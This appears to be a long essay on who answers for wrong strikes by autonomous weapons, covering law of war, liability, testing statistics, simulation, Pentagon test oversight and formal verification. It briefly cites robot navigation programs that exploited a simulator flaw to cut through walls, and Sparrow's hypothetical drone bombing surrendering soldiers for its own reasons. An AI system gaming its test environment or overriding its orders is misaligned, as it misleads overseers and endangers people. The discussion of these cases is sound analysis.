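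Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied a similar argument to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, for reasons of its own, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. His main premise is that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. Otherwise, he writes, we treat our enemies like vermin, and grieving relatives cannot learn who killed their family member or why. He allows for accidents, but rejects any type of weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible.

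Sparrow looks for someone to hold responsible when an autonomous weapon attacks the wrong target. The programmers may have warned the army that this could happen, and the more the machine learns for itself, the less they can predict what it will do. The officer who launched it took a risk, much as an officer firing long-range artillery does. Sparrow accepts that comparison for weapons that are merely unpredictable, but not for a machine that really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders then influence its actions without determining them. Nobody can punish the machine, because it cannot suffer. If engineers built one that could, it would be a moral person, and sending it to war would be no better than sending a soldier. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

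Sparrow's argument does not cover most of the drones described so far, because he likens existing weapons to other long-range weapons that may go astray. The invented drone compares images with a target profile and has no reasons of its own, so for Sparrow its commander would answer for the tractor driver's death. A general AI model that plans a mission comes closer to the aircraft in his example, though it is far from clear that such a model has goals of its own.

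Matthias's argument also covers weapons whose neural networks stopped learning in the factory, since nobody can read what such a network has learned. But the rover in his example went wrong because of what it learned on Mars. An army that freezes a drone's software before launch can at least test the same software it will fly.

### Is it enough to know the odds?

The invented drone's operator cannot know which object the drone will strike, but can know that about half of its alarms will be wrong. One reply to the gap argument is that this knowledge makes the operator, or the commander who ordered the mission, responsible for the result. Matthias disagrees, writing that a statistic is no guarantee against errors and is therefore "not a useful answer to the responsibility question".

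In negligence law, a defendant needs to have foreseen only the kind of harm, not exactly how it came about, as Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out in *Law at the Speed of AI*. On their reading, a machine's unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk and so cannot serve as an excuse. This seems right, since we hold a drunk driver responsible even though he does not know whom he will hit.

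The argument that a commander is responsible for accepting the odds of hitting the wrong target fails if the commander did not know those odds and had no way to learn them. If the manufacturer supplied only the figure "99% accurate", some of the responsibility moves to the manufacturer and to the officials who bought the weapon without asking for more. A commander who did know the odds is responsible for taking a risk, which is a lesser wrong than killing on purpose, and the difference matters a great deal in criminal law.

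Sparrow compares autonomous weapons with child soldiers, who make their own decisions but are too young to answer for them. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, accept the comparison but conclude that someone is still answerable. Joseph Kony, who led the Lord's Resistance Army in Uganda, is responsible for killings by the children he abducted and armed. Anyone who gives a deadly task to someone not competent to do it is negligent and answers for the outcome. This reasoning applies to a commander who launches a drone with poor software over a village. It is weaker if the drone passed demanding tests, because it is then hard to say what the commander neglected.

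### Sharing responsibility and assigning it in advance

Another reply is that several people can be responsible at once. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command solves Sparrow's problem, since a hierarchy already spreads responsibility among the people in it. This fits the shooting down of the British Tornado in 2003, which resulted from broad software criteria, missing codes, a faulty transponder and poor training. Looking at the whole chain shows who has to explain what happened and fix it. But a criminal court cannot combine several people's minor faults into one crime, because each defendant must have done something criminal with the state of mind that the crime requires.

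Armies can also assign responsibility before anything goes wrong. Blycha and colleagues propose registering AI systems as legal objects, each tied to an identified person or organisation, with software that checks the legal limits on the system as it operates. Naming a person in advance makes it harder to shift blame afterwards. It might also weaken the "moral buffer" that Zampaglione and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, think autonomous weapons create. But an officer who must sign for a drone without seeing its test results, and cannot refuse to launch it, has no real control over it and becomes the scapegoat that Sparrow worried about.

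Simpson and Müller assign responsibility in advance, as engineers do for a bridge. A bridge has a "tolerance level", which is how reliable it must be in stated conditions. If it collapses because a 7-ton truck ignored its 5-ton limit, the driver is responsible. If it collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is responsible, and probably the inspector too. If it collapses after the kind of rain that comes once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is to blame, because guarding against such rain would have cost more than it was worth. Simpson and Müller accept that weapons would leave the same gap in blame, and they judge a weapon by whether it distributes risk fairly.

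For the hypothetical drone, the tolerance level might be a maximum rate of wrong strikes in specified terrain and weather. Only the record of many missions could show whether the drone had exceeded it. One tractor driver's death would not, just as one patient's hallucinations do not show that a malaria drug has more side effects than its regulator allows.

The comparison with bridges has two weaknesses. Heavy floods are rare, but in war an enemy tries every day to push a weapon outside the conditions it was built for, so cases where nobody is to blame could become common. And people who take a malaria drug benefit from it, while the tractor driver gains nothing from the drone. Simpson and Müller defend imposing some risk on such people, but anyone who defends this has to say how much risk is acceptable.

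### Is the gap worse than with other weapons?

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems need not create a responsibility gap, and that such a gap would not necessarily be a problem. Older weapons also kill people nobody chose as targets. When an artillery shell lands in the wrong street, usually nobody goes to prison, and few people conclude from this that artillery is immoral.

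The comparison with artillery is fair when a drone searches a small area that someone has just checked. It is weaker when the drone searches four square kilometres for 20 minutes. A gunner chooses where the shell should land, and most shells that miss land nearby, so the gunner knows roughly who is in danger. The hypothetical drone could strike any of 200 objects across the area. It is more like a landmine, and Sparrow thinks mines are wrong partly because nobody takes responsibility for whom they kill.

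Autonomous weapons might still kill fewer civilians. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports the argument that armies should be required to put AI in future weapons, because an ordinary shell falls without any check on what it will hit. If that is right, it is a strong reason to use autonomous weapons, but it does not show who should answer for the civilians they do kill.

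*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) goes further than the philosophers and claims to prove formally that accountability is impossible under specified conditions. Such a proof applies only where its conditions hold, and an army might avoid them by narrowing the mission or keeping better records.

### The operator at Zaporizhzhia

The law can already handle some parts of this problem, as the July 2026 strike on Zaporizhzhia shows. Ukraine's Prosecutor General's Office has opened war-crime investigations into other drone strikes under Article 438 of the country's criminal code. ZMINA's *Ukraine investigates over 16,000 Russian drone strikes on civilians* (2026) reports the number under investigation and notes that Russia denies targeting civilians intentionally. The International Criminal Court can also prosecute war crimes committed in Ukraine, but Russia is not a member and would not hand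 over suspects.

The court's founding treaty, the Rome Statute, normally requires intent and knowledge. To intend a consequence, a person must mean to cause it or be aware that it will occur "in the ordinary course of events". Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended the three deaths in Zaporizhzhia, and the answer is probably nobody. But the statute also makes it a crime to intentionally direct an attack against a civilian object, even if nobody dies. In Kramer's account, the operators programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station. If they meant to attack the station and knew it was civilian, it does not matter for that crime that the software chose which tank to hit.

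A prosecutor would have to prove who launched the drone, that the station was civilian and that the crew knew the facts that made it civilian. Russia could argue that the station supplied army vehicles, which might make it a military objective. The target categories listed in the software's code and the coordinates in the navigation software would be useful evidence. Local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia had aimed its trial drones at pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment centres. Repeated attacks on petrol stations are hard to explain as accidents, but they don't show which crew was responsible. Investigators also can't trace a radio link back to the operator if the drone never transmits, so they would probably need intercepted calls, captured documents or a witness from the unit.

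#### When the operator only took a risk

The operator of the invented drone is harder to convict. This operator wants to destroy armoured vehicles, knows that the drone has a 44% chance of striking something else, and launches it anyway. That is reckless, but whether it is a war crime depends on the court. In the Lubanga case, the International Criminal Court read its statute as excluding people who merely accept a risk, and its appeals judges required "virtual certainty" that the consequence would follow. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in the Galić case, about the shelling and sniping of Sarajevo, that "wilfully" attacking civilians includes doing so recklessly. The operator might therefore be guilty under the tribunal's standard but not the court's.

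The stricter standard is harder to apply to repeated missions. If the operator flew ten such missions, each with an independent 44% chance of a wrong strike, the chance of at least one would be 99.7%. The operator would be virtually certain of a wrong strike somewhere in the series, but not on any particular mission. The Lubanga test does not clearly settle whether that is enough, which matters because armies will launch these drones in large numbers.

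### The commander

A commander who ordered an attack on a civilian petrol station is in much the same legal position as the crew. In the Blaškić appeal of 2004, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia also held that a person can be guilty of ordering a crime if they give an order while aware of a substantial likelihood that someone will commit that crime in carrying it out.

Command responsibility is a separate doctrine for commanders who fail to control their troops. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, military commanders answer for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew, or should have known, about the crimes and did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. The doctrine is hard to apply to a commander who lets a faulty drone fly, because it requires a subordinate to have committed a crime, and a drone cannot commit one. If the crew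 also lacked the required intent, there was no crime for the commander to prevent or punish.

Courts could extend command responsibility by treating the drone as a kind of subordinate, but they would have little precedent for it. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) points out that Blaškić does not support the "should have known" standard in the Rome Statute, because the appeals judges in that case rejected negligence as a basis for command responsibility. The paper also notes that commanders authorise the mission well before the strike, so they can say they knew nothing about what the machine did later.

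That excuse should get weaker with each strike. After 6 July, a Russian commander who had read about the deaths could hardly claim not to know that this type of drone might fly into an apartment block. To prove knowledge, prosecutors would look for damage reports, complaints from crews, test results and warnings from the developer. An army that never checks what its drones hit produces few such documents, which gives it a reason not to check. The statute's "should have known" wording helps prosecutors here, but only if a subordinate has committed a crime.

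### The developer and the supplier

Under the Rome Statute, a developer is guilty of assisting a war crime only if they acted for the purpose of facilitating it. Other courts have accepted knowledge as enough. In the 2000s a Dutch court convicted the businessman Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes for selling Saddam Hussein's government a chemical he knew it would use to make poison gas. The people who trained the Zaporizhzhia drone's software to recognise propane tanks might be in a similar position if they knew the army would use it to attack civilian petrol stations. The best evidence would be the training images, the army's specification and the messages between the army and the developers, all of which are probably in Russia.

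Nvidia, which does not sell its computer modules in Russia, has a much weaker connection to the crime. It told Kramer that the modules are widely available through resellers. Without proof that the company knew where particular modules were going, it is hard to see what it would be guilty of.

A civil suit does not need to prove a crime, but the family must still identify the company and find a court with power over it. They must also show that a defect caused the death, and it may be unclear what the defect was. In Zaporizhzhia, the recognition software may have worked as intended while the navigation failed. The company could also answer that it built what the army ordered. In the United States, this defence can succeed if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them and the company disclosed the dangers it knew about.

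American courts have dealt with a comparable case. In 1988 the warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for a fighter, killing 290 people. Relatives sued the US government and companies that had worked on the ship's Aegis air-defence system. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the suit in 1992, reasoning that in wartime encounters the military owes no duty of reasonable care to the people against whom it directs force. The ruling protected the companies as well.

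Blycha and colleagues note that the European Union's newer product liability rules take account of a product's ability to keep learning after it is sold. That could help someone injured by a delivery robot, but it offers little to the victims of a foreign army's weapon. Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants a new treaty to make the companies that build these systems liable, and objects that the text drafted by UN experts assigns those companies no responsibility.

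### The state

A state can be responsible for an unlawful attack even if no one had criminal intent. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and must pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. In the Zaporizhzhia case, Ukraine would have to show that Russian forces launched the drone and that the attack broke a rule, such as the ban on attacking civilian objects or the duty to take precautions. Ukraine might be able to prove both from the wreckage and the pattern of strikes, without identifying any individual soldier.

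Finding a court is difficult. The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, needs Russia's consent in some form. The European Court of Human Rights does not cover Russian conduct after September 2022, when Russia stopped being a party to its convention. Courts in other countries usually grant foreign states immunity for what their armed forces do. The Council of Europe set up a Register of Damage for Ukraine in 2023, which collects claims but does not pay them.

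#### Paying without a crime

In 2016 the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed a remedy that she called "war torts". A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can claim compensation. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) summarises her argument that harm done by autonomous weapons calls for state responsibility because no individual acts with the required intent. The state would pay for serious violations of the law of war, and victims would not have to prove that anyone had committed a crime.

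The effect would depend on what the family still had to prove. A state can already be held responsible without criminal intent, so a rule that covers only violations would mainly add a clearer route to payment. If the operator of the hypothetical drone had taken every feasible precaution, the tractor driver's family might still get nothing. A stricter rule would make the state pay for every wrong strike, however careful its soldiers had been.

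The stricter version would also give armies a financial reason to buy better software. Suppose every wrong strike kills one civilian and the state pays $200,000 in compensation. With a false alarm rate of 1%, the invented mission hits a wrong object 44% of the time, so compensation averages $88,000 per mission. With a rate of 0.1%, it hits a wrong object 6.6% of the time, and the average falls to about $13,000. Searching a smaller area would save money too.

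States sometimes compensate the families of people they kill by mistake. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians killed when a US warship shot down their airliner in 1988, without accepting legal liability. But that took eight years and a case before the International Court of Justice, and Russia is unlikely to do the same for Ukrainian families during the war. A rich state might also pay compensation and carry on as before. And it would be odd to compensate the family of a man killed by an autonomous drone but not a family whose house was hit by a stray shell, though that may be an argument for compensating both.

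### What the machine would have to record

None of these claims is likely to succeed without evidence of what people told the machine to do and what its sensors detected. For a one-way attack drone, that evidence would be spread across several places.

| Record | What it could show | Where it is after the strike |
|---|---|---|
| Area, time limit, target profile and threshold | What the operator meant to attack | Launching unit, and perhaps the wreck |
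| Intelligence on who was in the area | Whether people took precautions | Launching unit |
| Software version and test results | What the commander and developer knew about errors | Army and developer |
| Camera frames, scores and positions in flight | What the software matched, and whether the drone left its area | Usually destroyed |
| Link status and operator commands | Whether a person could have stopped the attack | Control station, if there was a link |

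Remotely piloted drones produce some of this evidence because the pilot needs video to steer. Human Rights Watch analysed 83 videos of Russian drone attacks in the Ukrainian city of Kherson. Russian operators had posted recordings of many such attacks on social media, and in some cases researchers could match the footage to what witnesses described. A drone with no link sends its operator no video, so the operator may be much harder to prosecute than a pilot, even if just as responsible.

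Engineers could have a drone transmit one picture and its position just before it attacks, though jamming may block the message. They could also store the flight record in a part of the drone built to survive the explosion. An army may object that the enemy would learn from a captured record. Encrypting the record would prevent that, but investigators couldn't read it either unless someone outside the army held a key. The module that investigators read in Zaporizhzhia was unencrypted.

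If the software mistakes a tractor for a tank, investigators who have the original frames and the exact software version can rerun the classification, then alter the picture to see what caused the match. A score of 0.93 in a log would not explain the mistake. With a general AI model, investigators would also need the full text of the order and every intermediate step, because the same order can produce a different plan the next time.

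The army that launched the drone controls most of these records and has a motive to lose them. One safeguard would be to give an outside body a digital fingerprint of each mission file before launch. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the contents, but the outside body could later use it to check whether anyone had altered the file. It would not prove that the file was complete in the first place, and no outside body can make a state at war take part.

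### The police robot in Dallas

On 7 July 2016, Micah Johnson shot and killed five police officers in Dallas, then took cover in a college building. After negotiations failed, police steered a bomb-disposal robot close to him by remote control and killed him by detonating an explosive they had attached to it.

People chose Johnson as the target, drove the robot and set off the charge, so the attack was not autonomous and none of the problems of the responsibility gap arose. The police chief, David Brown, publicly defended the decision and said he had seen no other option. In 2018 a grand jury declined to charge the officers. Critics could still argue that the police should have waited longer, but they knew who had made the decision and what the police had known.

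The law that applied was also stricter than the law of war. Soldiers may attack an enemy combatant who is asleep or retreating, because of their status. Police may generally use deadly force only against someone who poses a serious threat to life, and international standards allow intentional killing only when it is strictly unavoidable to protect life. American courts ask whether the force was reasonable from the viewpoint of an officer on the scene, given the facts at that moment. Johnson had killed five people and was still armed.

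If police sent an autonomous robot to search a building for "an armed man" and use force against him, someone would have to judge that force was justified before anyone had seen him. The man it found might have put down his gun, or he might be a security guard or a frightened resident. A military target profile can describe things that soldiers may lawfully attack on sight, such as tanks. Police have no equivalent, because matching a description never by itself makes it lawful for them to kill someone.

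## How much can testing prove?

A commander can answer for the odds of a wrong strike only if somebody has measured them. The invented drone's 95% detection rate and 1% false alarm rate would have to come from tests. How much to trust those rates depends on how many trials the testers ran, what they put in front of the camera and what has changed since.

### Verification, validation and two stages of testing

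Engineers *verify* a system by checking that it meets its written specification. If the specification forbids a drone to leave the search area, they can feed its navigation software thousands of simulated positions near the boundary and check that it turns back every time. They *validate* a system by checking that it does what its users need. A drone required to recognise tanks could meet its specification and still waste a warhead on a tank that burned out a month ago.

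Verification alone would probably not have saved the British Tornado in 2003, because Patriot's software seems to have applied its overly broad criteria correctly.

*Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, describes the main stages of testing. Contractors and the government carry out *developmental testing* early, to get feedback on the design. Engineers might fly the invented drone past a parked troop carrier at ten different distances, find that it misses the vehicle beyond 400 metres, change the software and fly it again. The government carries out *operational testing* before full-rate production, to find out whether the weapon works in realistic conditions. Ordinary soldiers would launch the drone over ground the engineers had never seen, while another unit jammed it and set out decoys. Separate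 live-fire tests measure how well a weapon destroys its target and survives attack.

Operational tests have traditionally used weapons from the first small production batch. A small batch limits the number of trials, and a few trials provide little evidence about rare errors.

### How many clean trials are enough?

Let *p* be the chance that the drone classifies a non-target as a target in any one trial. The chance that it gets one object right is 1 − *p*, and the chance that it gets *n* objects right in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1%, a run of 100 correct answers has a probability of about 37%, so a drone that bad would often pass a test with 100 objects. Testers want a clean run to be unlikely, by convention no more than 5% likely, if the error rate is *p* or worse:

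(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* when *p* is small, the answer is roughly 3 divided by *p*. The table also gives the number of trials needed if the drone makes one error, and the flying time for an error-free run at the invented mission's six seconds per object.

| Error rate to rule out | Trials with no error | Trials with one error | Flying time for a clean run |
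|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 30 minutes |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 5 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 47,437 | 50 hours |

The hypothetical drone needs a false alarm rate of about 0.01%, as in the last row, for only 1% of its alarms to be wrong.

The 95% means that a drone with an error rate of 1% or worse has at most a 5% chance of getting through 299 trials without an error. It does not mean that a drone that passes is 95% likely to have an error rate below 1%. If an army tested 100 designs that all had an error rate of 1%, about five would pass, even though none is better than 1%.

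A drone must also be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. One with an actual false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the limit in the last row, would still have about a one in four chance of making at least one error in 29,956 trials.

Showing that a system fails very rarely can take an impractical amount of testing. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider software on which lives depend, where engineers may want less than one failure in a billion hours. Showing that with 95% confidence takes about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years on one computer. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, make a similar argument about driverless cars. To show with 95% confidence that such cars cause no more deaths per mile than American drivers, who cause about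 1.09 per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years.

The formula behind the fifty-hour figure assumes that the trials are independent, that they take place under the conditions of real use, and that the software stays the same, but armed drones violate all three assumptions.

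### Why the numbers do not carry over to war

Trials are independent if knowing the result of one does not help predict the result of another. Flying past the same tractor 100 times does not give 100 independent trials, because software that classifies the tractor correctly once will usually do so again. Statisticians who survey people in groups, such as households, correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. Here *m* is the number of passes at each object, and *ρ* measures how alike the results for one object are, from 0 (no more alike than results for different objects) to 1 (always the same).

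Suppose testers make 100 passes at each of 100 objects, and *ρ* is 0.5. Their 10,000 trials then give about as much information as 200 independent trials, too few to rule out an error rate of even 1%. Using ten drones instead of one doesn't help if all ten carry the same software. The testers need more objects, such as different tractors, cars and wrecks, and for the last row of the table they need almost 30,000.

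The trials must also contain the same mix of conditions as real missions. Suppose the drone has a false alarm rate of 0.1% over summer farmland, where the testers flew, and 5% over snow. If one real mission in ten takes place over snow, the average rate is 0.59%, about six times the rate in the tests. Extra trials in summer would not reveal the higher rate over snow, however many were flown. A gap this large is plausible, since the best method in Liu and colleagues' matched test lost most of its accuracy when the terrain changed.

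Testers can wait for winter to test a drone in snow, but they cannot sample the tactics an enemy will use next year, partly because the enemy will study the drone before choosing them. The US Department of Defense requires confidence that its weapons will work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", so someone on the American side has to play the enemy, and the test result depends on how inventive that person is.

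Strictly speaking, testing has to start again from zero after every software update, because the earlier results are for the old version. If a developer updated the drone every two or three weeks, about as often as Ukraine reportedly learns of a new Russian device, the testers would have to find another 30,000 objects each time.

The department still has a good reason to want fast updates. Before it fields an autonomous weapon, tests must show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. If an army discovers that its drone mistakes two tractors for tanks, it should correct the fault that week, even though the corrected drone will have no test record of its own.

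Testers are not allowed to create some of the most important conditions. They can't send an armed drone over a village to count how many villagers it attacks, and enemy crews won't take part in tests, so they have to use captured vehicles, mock-ups and actors who raise their hands on cue. A mock-up that looks right to a person may have the wrong heat pattern for a thermal camera. Testers can also replace the explosive with a recorder that notes what the drone would have struck. But if they stop the flight early to protect the object, they don't test the last seconds, which is when the Zaporizhzhia drone flew into the wall of an apartment building.

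### What simulation adds

Simulated trials are cheap and can include people whom a real test would endanger. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a project on drones that inspect underground mines and must find their own way back if they lose their signal. The project's engineers combined laboratory experiments with a simulator that includes obstacles such as humans.

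Thirty thousand simulator runs without an error put an upper limit only on the drone's error rate in the simulator. To apply that limit to the field, engineers must know how much the error rates in the simulator and the field differ. Showing by field trials alone that they differ by less than 1 in 10,000 would take about as many trials as testing the drone entirely in the field.

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, measured how well a simulator predicted real results for robots that navigate indoors. They scanned a laboratory to build a virtual copy, then ran nine navigation programs both in the copy and on a real robot. The correlation between simulated and real success was only 0.18, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. Programs that did better in the simulator often did no better in the room, mainly because they had learned to exploit a flaw in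 the simulator that let them slide along walls and take shortcuts that don't exist.

When the researchers changed the simulator's settings, the correlation rose to 0.844. A simulator can therefore become a fairly good guide, but the researchers needed the real runs to find out which settings worked. Nine programs in one laboratory are also a small sample. A correlation shows whether programs that do better in simulation also do better in reality, but it does not give an error rate. A drone maker with a correlation of 0.844 could use the simulator to choose between two versions of its software, but not to claim a false alarm rate of 0.01%.

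Simulation can also miss problems in robots that handle objects. Farrell and colleagues describe a project on a robotic arm for catching space debris, which had 20 written requirements, such as avoiding collisions and gripping in the right place. Some requirements appeared to be met in simulation, but tests on a physical rig revealed gaps. Engineers can only simulate what they know how to model, and in another of the projects, which involved an underwater vehicle, the currents were only partly known.

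Testing in a simulator is particularly unreliable for software trained in the same simulator. The developers of the Zaporizhzhia drone's software reportedly trained it in virtual reality. If they had also tested it there, any mistake in how the virtual fuel tanks looked would have affected both the training and the test, and the drone would have passed despite the mistake.

### Coverage, provocation and old evidence

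*Scenario coverage* measures how much of the range of possible conditions the tests include. Suppose the testers of the hypothetical drone distinguish five kinds of terrain, four kinds of weather, three levels of light, eight viewing directions and four enemy countermeasures. That makes 1,920 combinations. Covering every pair of conditions at least once, such as each terrain from each direction, takes at least 40 tests, but those tests could miss a failure that occurs only when snow, low light and a particular viewing direction are combined.

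Good coverage of different combinations of conditions prevents testers from running 299 trials in the same conditions, such as on one sunny afternoon. They still can't estimate an error rate from it unless they also know how often each combination occurs in real missions.

The Department of Defense applies a similar idea to a weapon's internal settings. After the first round of operational tests, it requires additional testing of each new or revised "operating state", meaning the status of the system. The loss of the American F/A-18 in 2003 shows why. If the Army had tested Patriot in automatic mode with its launchers on standby, it could have learned that ordering the launchers ready would fire a missile whenever the system was reporting a threat.

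A drone with a language model as its planner is much harder to test this way. Its state includes the full text of the order and everything the model has written since, and nobody can list every possible state.

Testers can also try to provoke failures. For the invented drone, they might look for farm machinery that resembles a tank from above, or run several drones close together to see whether their radios interfere. One false alarm found this way is more useful to engineers deciding what to fix than many correct answers about ordinary cars. It is little help in estimating the error rate, though, because the testers chose the objects for being difficult. If they find no failures, that is reassuring to the extent that they were skilled and had enough time. A manufacturer that employs its own testers has some reason to choose less skilled ones or limit their time.

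Evidence from earlier versions can reduce the number of new trials. Suppose the old version completed 20,000 trials without an error, and engineers judge each of those to be worth half a trial of the new version. They would then need 19,956 new trials for the last row of the table instead of 29,956. But the formula can't show whether a half is the right discount. If an update changes only the navigation code, and the camera still films from the same heights and angles, the old recognition tests may count almost in full.

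Retraining the recognition software is riskier. Extra training made Liezenga and colleagues' models better on some footage and worse on other footage, so test results from before the training would have been wrong for both. Replaying old recordings through the new version catches some of these changes with little effort. But developers who do this repeatedly may end up adjusting the software to the recordings, which makes each error-free replay weaker evidence than the last.

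Combat use gives an army the most realistic evidence of how the drone performs, though any wrong strikes it reveals have already killed people. The department wants data collected after fielding, but a one-way drone without a link sends none back, and an army can count only the wrong strikes it learns about.

Incomplete kinds of evidence can support each other when their weaknesses differ. A team in Farrell and colleagues' collection used both mathematical verification and simulated tests to check a robot that hands table legs to a factory worker. The robot was supposed to let go only when the worker's gaze, hand position and grip were all right. If both methods show that it waits for this, an error in the simulator alone cannot explain the result.

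### What the Pentagon asks of its testers

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires rigorous testing of autonomous weapons, whichever purchasing route a programme takes. Testers must analyse unexpected behaviour, check that the AI is robust and repeat tests after changes, using simulation "whenever feasible". In December 2024 the department added a manual on the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

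The directive sets no maximum error rate. It calls for a standard "consistent with the potential consequences" of an unintended engagement, and makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. A single limit for all weapons would make little sense, because a ship's missile defence and a drone over farmland put different people at risk. But without a limit for each weapon, nobody can work out how many trials that weapon needs, and a programme manager short of time can describe 300 trials as "rigorous".

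GAO's 2025 report also found that, for most spending on weapons, the department's test policies did not properly require programmes to involve testers early, test in repeated rounds or use *digital twins*, which are virtual copies of a physical system. The department fully agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

GAO compares testing to the "canary in the coal mine" because tests mostly reveal that the original plans were too optimistic, although programme officials often blame the tests for delays. GAO's comparison suggests that cutting tests would hide delays more than prevent them, but a badly organised test programme can also waste time.

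### Fewer people to check the tests

The army, navy and air force run their own operational tests. A separate Pentagon office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees these tests and by law must approve the test plans of the largest weapon programmes. The office exists because a service that wants a weapon may be tempted to set an easy test.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office to cut its civilian staff and drop any work the law did not require. The tables in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89 authorised civilian positions before the order, 30 a month later and 45 in January 2026. The teams for air and land warfare, which would probably oversee most armed drones, went from 33 positions to 11. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), citing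 Hegseth's memo, puts the starting total at 126, which would make the cut larger.

The number of programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some had finished testing, and the department had cancelled or merged others, so the fall overstates the loss of oversight. The remaining staff told GAO they each had more programmes, often in fields they did not know well. They mentioned electronic warfare in particular, which includes the jamming an armed drone is almost certain to meet. Work also stopped on a support contract, which disrupted access to test data for about two months, according to GAO.

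These officials had just seen colleagues lose their jobs, which may have inclined them to describe the reorganisation's effects negatively. GAO reported a higher risk that weapons with undocumented faults would reach soldiers, but it did not identify any that had. It also acknowledged that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes.

Small drones could escape the office's attention more easily than fighter jets. The Pentagon increasingly buys weapons through a faster route, the "middle tier of acquisition", in which programmes are meant to finish within five years. In February 2026 the office oversaw 15 of roughly 110 such programmes. Military Times reports that the office's staff worried the services might choose this route to avoid operational tests. The directive would still require developers to test their drones, but an outsider would be less likely to notice if they did it badly.

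Hegseth defended the wider change in November 2025, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The argument has merit, because soldiers can die while waiting for a better weapon. It works best when the people who gain from the speed also bear the risk, as with a new radio that sometimes fails. With a search drone that nobody has tested properly, much of the risk falls on civilians such as tractor drivers.

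#### The proposed budget cut

The administration then asked Congress to cut the office's funding by two-thirds. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), the research and testing part of its budget request, shows $336.1 million for 2026 and a request of $112.4 million for 2027. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that the administration wants $53.6 billion to expand drone production. The office's request is about 0.2% of that. The services pay for most of their own tests, so the request doesn't cover all of the Pentagon's spending on testing, but it is close to what the Pentagon would spend on independent review of the results.

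Congress had already objected to the staff cuts. In a legally non-binding statement accompanying the 2026 spending bill, lawmakers praised the office for helping to prevent "catastrophic failure" of weapons, Tony Capaccio of Bloomberg News reported. A draft bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would give the office $127.4 million for 2027, which is $15 million more than the administration requested but 62% less than in 2026. The House Appropriations Committee approved its defence bill by 34 votes to 27 on 24 June (*Committee Approves FY27 Defense Appropriations Act*, 2026). A Senate committee's draft policy bill would make the same office responsible for checking that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions, as Liang notes.

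In mid-November 2026 the cut was still undecided. Defense Daily's *Kaine* reported that Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle the spending and policy bills together. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described a growing risk that Congress would instead pass a year-long continuing resolution, a stopgap law that normally keeps spending at about the previous year's level. The office might then keep most of its money for another year, but rehiring specialists in electronic warfare would probably take longer.

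## What can proofs and on-board monitors guarantee?

Tests can cover only some of the situations a drone will meet, so engineers also use mathematical proofs and on-board monitors. A proof can cover every situation that a model of the drone allows, and a monitor, which is a small supervising program, can keep the drone within set limits whatever its main software does.

### Checking every case

*Formal verification* is a mathematical check that a system has a stated property. It starts from a model, a simplified description of the states the system can be in and how it moves between them. An engineer writes the property in a precise notation, then either proves it by logical steps (theorem proving) or has a computer check every state the model can reach (model checking).

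Suppose the property is that the invented drone's weapon is never armed outside the permitted area. In a first design, the software arms the weapon inside the area and disarms it once the drone is outside. The model has four states, since the drone is inside or outside and the weapon is armed or safe. A model checker would find a violation in two steps, in which the weapon arms inside the area and the drone then crosses the boundary before the software disarms it. The tool prints this sequence, called a *counterexample*, so the engineers can see what to fix.

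They might add a strip along the inner edge of the area, where the software must disarm the weapon before the drone flies on. The model now has six states. Starting with the drone inside and the weapon safe, the computer can reach five of them but never the sixth, in which the drone is outside with its weapon armed. This proves the property for the model, which assumes that the drone cannot cross the strip before the weapon is safe. A drone that flies at 30 metres a second and takes half a second to disarm its weapon needs a strip at least 15 metres wide. If the strip is narrower, the proof does not apply.

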